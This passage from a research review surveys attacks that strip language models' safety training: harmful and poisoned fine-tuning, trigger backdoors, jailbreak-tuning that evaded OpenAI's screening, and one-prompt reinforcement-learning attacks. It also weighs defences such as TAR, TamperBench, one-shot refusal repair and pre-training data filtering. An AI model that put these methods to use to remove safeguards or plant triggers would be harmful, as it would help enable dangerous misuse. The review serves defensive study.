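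Ji and colleagues interpret their result as elasticity instead. Pre-training uses vastly more data than any later stage, so on their account a model tends to return to what it learned there, and larger models do so more strongly. Their experiment cannot distinguish this from larger models learning faster, because angry film reviews and unsafe answers are both common in pre-training data. It also covers only three sizes of one model family, and they leave measuring how elasticity changes with size to future work.

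The grading may account for part of the trend too. StrongREJECT scores depend on the quality of the answers as well as on refusals. If a small and a large model both stop refusing half of the requests, the large one will probably write better answers and score higher, even though both have lost the same amount of safety training. *TamperBench* (2026) reports something similar for two kinds of Llama model, which had similar refusal rates but different scores, mainly because the quality of their answers differed. Dombrowski's team, as described earlier, found that fine-tuning damages answer quality less in larger Llama models, which would widen the gap further.

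The timing of the effect gives this explanation some support. The slope for harmful answers was 0.037 after one pass through the data and 0.062 after two, then stayed roughly level until the fifth. If larger models only learned faster, the smaller ones should eventually have begun to catch up, whereas a lasting difference in answer quality would keep the gap open. But five passes may have been too few for the smaller models to close it. Separate slopes for refusals and for answer quality would help decide between the two explanations.

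A model that gives better harmful answers is more dangerous whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. If large models have weaker safety training, developers could try to strengthen it as they scale up. If they just learn faster, any fix that slows the learning of harmful behaviour might also make the model worse at learning what honest customers want to teach it.

### Smaller doses and fixed numbers

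The lowest nonzero poisoning rate FAR.AI tested was 0.5%. Real rates may be lower because developers and providers try to filter out harmful data, and the size trend would matter less if it faded at lower rates. To check for this, Bowen's team added a regression term that lets the size trend vary with the poisoning rate. After one pass, the trend for harmful answers was weaker at lower rates. From the second pass on, there was no clear sign of this, and for political bias the trend eventually became stronger at lower rates. The team calls the analysis exploratory and warns against reading much into it, which is sensible because the rates differ by only a factor of four.

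A later study suggests that the number of poisoned documents may matter more than the poisoning rate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more clean text, as they would in practice. The planted documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest one's.

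Souly and colleagues say that this agrees with FAR.AI's result, because a smaller share of poison was enough to corrupt the larger models. That follows only if clean data dilutes the poison at least a little, so that a larger model, trained on more clean data, must be more susceptible to be equally affected. They found little sign of dilution in their own experiments. Halving or doubling the clean text made little difference for the two smaller models, and neither did raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests after a trigger. If dilution is negligible, the constant number of poisoned documents means that model size made almost no difference either.

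Both studies can still be right. The gibberish experiment involved no safety training, tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and used simple triggers for what Anthropic, whose researchers took part, called "low-stakes behaviors". FAR.AI's poisoning had to undo refusals that developers had trained into the models, and its largest model was more than five times the size of the largest in the gibberish experiment.

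Every training set in FAR.AI's experiments had 5,000 examples, so the number of harmful examples always changed in proportion to their rate. The untested range between 0 and 0.5% is therefore also the range between 0 and 25 harmful examples. If the number matters rather than the rate, a customer's dataset of 100,000 examples could have a rate well below any that FAR.AI tested and still contain more than enough harmful examples to corrupt a model.

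The size trend hardly matters to an attacker who controls the training, because purely harmful data removed nearly all refusals from both Yang's 7-billion-parameter models and Lermen's 70-billion-parameter Llama. The trend matters more to a company that trains on other people's data and cannot find every bad example, since the few it misses may corrupt its largest models more.

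## Can it be prevented? Provider screening and tamper-resistant training

A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect a customer's data before training, test the finished model before handing it over, and moderate the model's answers during use. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists these as the existing defences. The developer of an open-weight model cannot use any of them, so any protection has to be built into the parameters before release.

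### What OpenAI's screening caught

When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it seems to have relied on the model's own safety training. After Zhan and colleagues disclosed that they had removed GPT-4's refusals, the company began filtering out some harmful training prompts. This made the attack harder, but the team's examples still passed the filter when they published their study. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, which it opened to fine-tuning in summer 2024, OpenAI also tested each fine-tuned model and disabled any whose answers broke the company's usage policy.

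OpenAI has not published full details, so much of this history is what Bowen and colleagues could infer from outside. They learned most from their own poisoning experiments, in which they put the datasets described in the previous section through OpenAI's API:

| Training data | GPT-4o mini runs that OpenAI blocked | GPT-4o runs that OpenAI blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Book passages only | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
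| Book passages and harmful answers | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Book passages and political bias | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Safe code only | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Code with a hidden trigger | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The second row supports screening, because OpenAI blocked every model whose training data contained harmful answers, even at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The data filter produced only one of the 15 blocks in the table, and the test of the finished model produced the other 14. OpenAI did not run such a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 and blocked none of their runs, although both models learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI keeps the data filter lenient because a stricter one would turn away too many honest customers.

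The other rows are harder to explain. OpenAI blocked three of the four runs that used only book passages. These may not have been false alarms, since harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. But OpenAI allowed all four GPT-4o models trained on the same kind of passages plus biased articles, and GPT-4o's bias score came close to the maximum. It also allowed all ten coding runs. Most of those models had not learned the trigger, but one version of GPT-4o mini had partly learned it.

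Nobody outside OpenAI could examine a blocked model, so a block does not prove that the model had learned to give harmful answers. For GPT-4o mini, a block is very weak evidence of this because fine-tuning on the harmless data also led to a block.

Screening can also affect honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a fine-tuned model was rejected even though an earlier one, trained on the same dataset with the same settings, had been approved. Someone replied that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

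### Jailbreak-tuning

FAR.AI's researchers also found that jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a particular kind of jailbreak, got past OpenAI's screening, including the test of the finished model. GPT-4o resisted the jailbreak before fine-tuning, refusing 94% of harmful test requests, but refused 4% afterwards. According to Bowen and colleagues, one researcher thought of the attack in a morning and carried it out in an afternoon.

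The work began as part of their data-poisoning preprint and grew into a separate paper, in which Murphy and colleagues report that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all vulnerable. The altered models complied fully with requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to the paper. Newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones. Jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts also worked better in fine-tuning, so the team thinks defences against the two might also be linked.

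This is strong evidence that the screening of the time could not stop a skilled attacker. It is weaker evidence about unskilled attackers, whom the tests of finished models would probably have caught. It also dates quickly, because providers can change their checks at any time.

### Who can still fine-tune a closed model

A provider can also stop selling fine-tuning. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the service as winding down. According to the company's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers can start new training runs only until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the subjects of the 2023 experiments, for removal on 23 October 2026. The notice gives no reason for the closure,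 so it should not count as an admission that screening failed.

Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Google sells it for its Gemini models, and its tutorial *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. The software company Tessl reports that businesses can still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service.

Screening now usually includes a test of the finished model. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company checks all fine-tuned models. In a March 2025 version of its documentation, Microsoft described a similar arrangement for its Azure cloud, with an automatic check of the training data followed by simulated conversations with the finished model. The conversations covered violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm but not hacking, so they would not show whether a model would help with hacking.

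### Practising against attacks

The best-known attempt at tamper resistance is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, runs a short simulated attack on it, and measures how well the safeguard held. Training then adjusts the original parameters so that the same attack would achieve less. Many rounds of this, with varied attacks, minimise the following quantity:

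λ₁ × average over attacks of L_danger(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_ability(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's parameters θ after a simulated attack. The first term is small if the attacked model is still safe, and the second is small if the unattacked model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λs set how much each goal counts.

How well the defence works depends heavily on how L_danger is defined. One option is to maximise the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack but quickly fell again, so this barely hindered the attacker. They had more success training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token of a dangerous text, and the defence eventually held throughout the simulated attacks.

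Their main results concern dangerous knowledge. They applied TAR to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, attacked it in up to 26 ways, and tested it on multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing scores 25%:

| Subject | Original model | TAR, before and after attacks | General knowledge, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
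| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

After most attacks, some with hundreds of training steps, the model still scored close to chance. No earlier method the team tested did nearly as well. But TAR lowered general knowledge scores by 7.5 to 12.6 points, a loss few developers would accept in a product. It was also less reliable against some kinds of attack not used in its training.

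For refusals, the gain was much smaller. After five attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, against 72.5% for the same model without TAR. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The paper's claim of strong tamper resistance therefore applies to restricting knowledge and hardly at all to refusals, which the 2023 experiments removed.

### TamperBench

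Developers of defences usually choose which attacks they report, which makes their results look better. *TamperBench* cites a review that found papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while tests by other researchers support only several hundred.

To compare models on equal terms, the *TamperBench* team tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, ranging from fine-tuning on harmless data to direct interference with a model's internal state. For each pair of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, the search can pick models that comply with everything but no longer work properly. When the team looked only for the most harmful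 answers, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, the worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 for every model. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. These figures are the highest of up to 360 attempts per model, so luck will have raised them a little. But the same models averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across the malicious attacks, so an attacker would not have needed to search for long. A few of the 21 models were base models without safety training, so their high scores are unsurprising.

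The limit on lost ability is less exact than it looks, because the team used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that answers 45% correctly, a 10% relative loss is 4.5 percentage points. The margin of error on a single score is almost as large:

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 560) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 points

Using the same questions before and after tampering removes part of this error, but some of the selected models may still have lost somewhat more than 10%.

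Smaller experiments suggest that larger models are no safer. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93 and the 8-billion version scored 0.83. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller version. After jailbreak-tuning, the two Qwen models scored about the same, at 0.88 and 0.89.

Jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, but its average was only slightly higher than that of ordinary harmful fine-tuning (0.84 versus 0.82). Its main advantage is therefore probably that it gets past screening, which open-weight models do not have.

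The defences did poorly. The published TAR model's worst-case score was 0.12 below that of the undefended Llama, but it got only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the original. Part of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The team also applied each of seven defences, including TAR, to three models. Two of the seven reduced both Llama models to 7% to 9% on MMLU-Pro and still failed to keep them safe.

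Some defences did help against a much weaker attack that used little training and a poisoning rate of 2%. One of them, Booster, cut a Qwen model's StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the team tuned Booster for that attack. Such defences could be useful to a provider, which can limit how much training a customer buys and reject data that is mostly harmful. People who download an open-weight model face no such limits.

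Even a defence that survived fine-tuning might not be enough. Yang's team had hoped for "self-destructing" models, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a small Llama with such a safeguard, along with two other models. Manipulating the prompts or the models' internal state, without any training, substantially increased their harmful answers.

### One prompt to break, one example to repair

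In February 2026, Microsoft researchers reduced the data needed for an attack to a single prompt (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *GRP-Obliteration*). They used a kind of reinforcement learning that developers normally use to make models behave better, but changed what it rewarded. They tested 15 open-weight models from six families, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The attack weakened the safety training of all 15 and left their abilities largely intact. The prompt was fairly mild, but in the model for which Microsoft gives a breakdown, compliance rose in every category of harmful request.

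The attack used only one prompt, but the model wrote many answers to it and a second model graded them, so the training signal came from all those grades. The result still undermines any defence that relies on harmful examples being hard for an attacker to find. Microsoft adds that it does not consider safety training ineffective, since the training reduces harmful output in many real products.

Repair can take just as little training. A month earlier, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, had fine-tuned several models on 100 harmful examples and then on a single example of a refusal. In Llama 3.1, the violation rate rose from 1.5% to 95.5% and then fell to 0%. In Mistral it went from 23.6% to 98.5% and back to 16.4%, and in Qwen 2.5 from 12.1% to 98.8% and back to 10%. The models kept what they had learned from harmless training data. Zhang and colleagues also repaired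 GPT-4.1, using ten examples because OpenAI's API accepts no fewer. In that case the damage came from harmless data and was slight, with a violation rate of 12.4%.

The proposed explanation is that nearly all refusal examples shift the parameters in the same few directions, roughly opposite to those of harmful training. One general example can therefore be as effective as hundreds. Refusals on narrow topics were less effective, and some left Llama 2 with a violation rate of up to 16.4%.

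A provider could add this repair step to the end of every customer's training run at almost no cost. It would be a sensible addition to screening, though the main experiments did not include jailbreak-tuning, the attack that providers most need to stop. It offers no protection against misuse of open-weight models, because whoever trains the model last decides how it behaves, and an attacker will leave the repair out.

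### Removing the knowledge

A model cannot provide information it never learned, even if it no longer refuses any request. But attempts to delete knowledge after pre-training have mostly just hidden it. In experiments by Tamirisa and colleagues, a widely used deletion method called RMU cut a model's score on the biology questions from 70.5% to 31.2%, but fine-tuning then raised it to 64.9%.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead proposes making open-weight models tamper-resistant by filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data. An attacker would then have to find the missing material and teach it to the model, which is much harder than removing refusals. *TamperBench* covers only refusal-based defences, so the poor results it reports are not evidence against this approach.

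How well filtering works probably depends on the subject. It may do little to prevent hacking, which relies heavily on general programming skill that no developer wants to remove. It may do more in parts of biology where the danger comes from specific facts, although researchers with legitimate reasons to ask would lose access to those facts too.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that cannot prevent tampering can still test what a tampered model could do before deciding whether to release it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, in the tests by Wallace and colleagues described earlier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the results and agreed that even the maliciously fine-tuned model stayed below the company's "High" level of risk in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

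OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open models in general more dangerous in biology. It found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests. This is a reasonable argument for releasing one model, but it would be a poor general rule. If each developer only has to show that its model is just slightly more dangerous than the last one, a series of small steps could lead to a model that nobody would have agreed to release at the start.

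In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that the leading developers of open-weight models had thoroughly tested what their models could do with the safeguards removed. They note that Meta generally did not publish any figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models.
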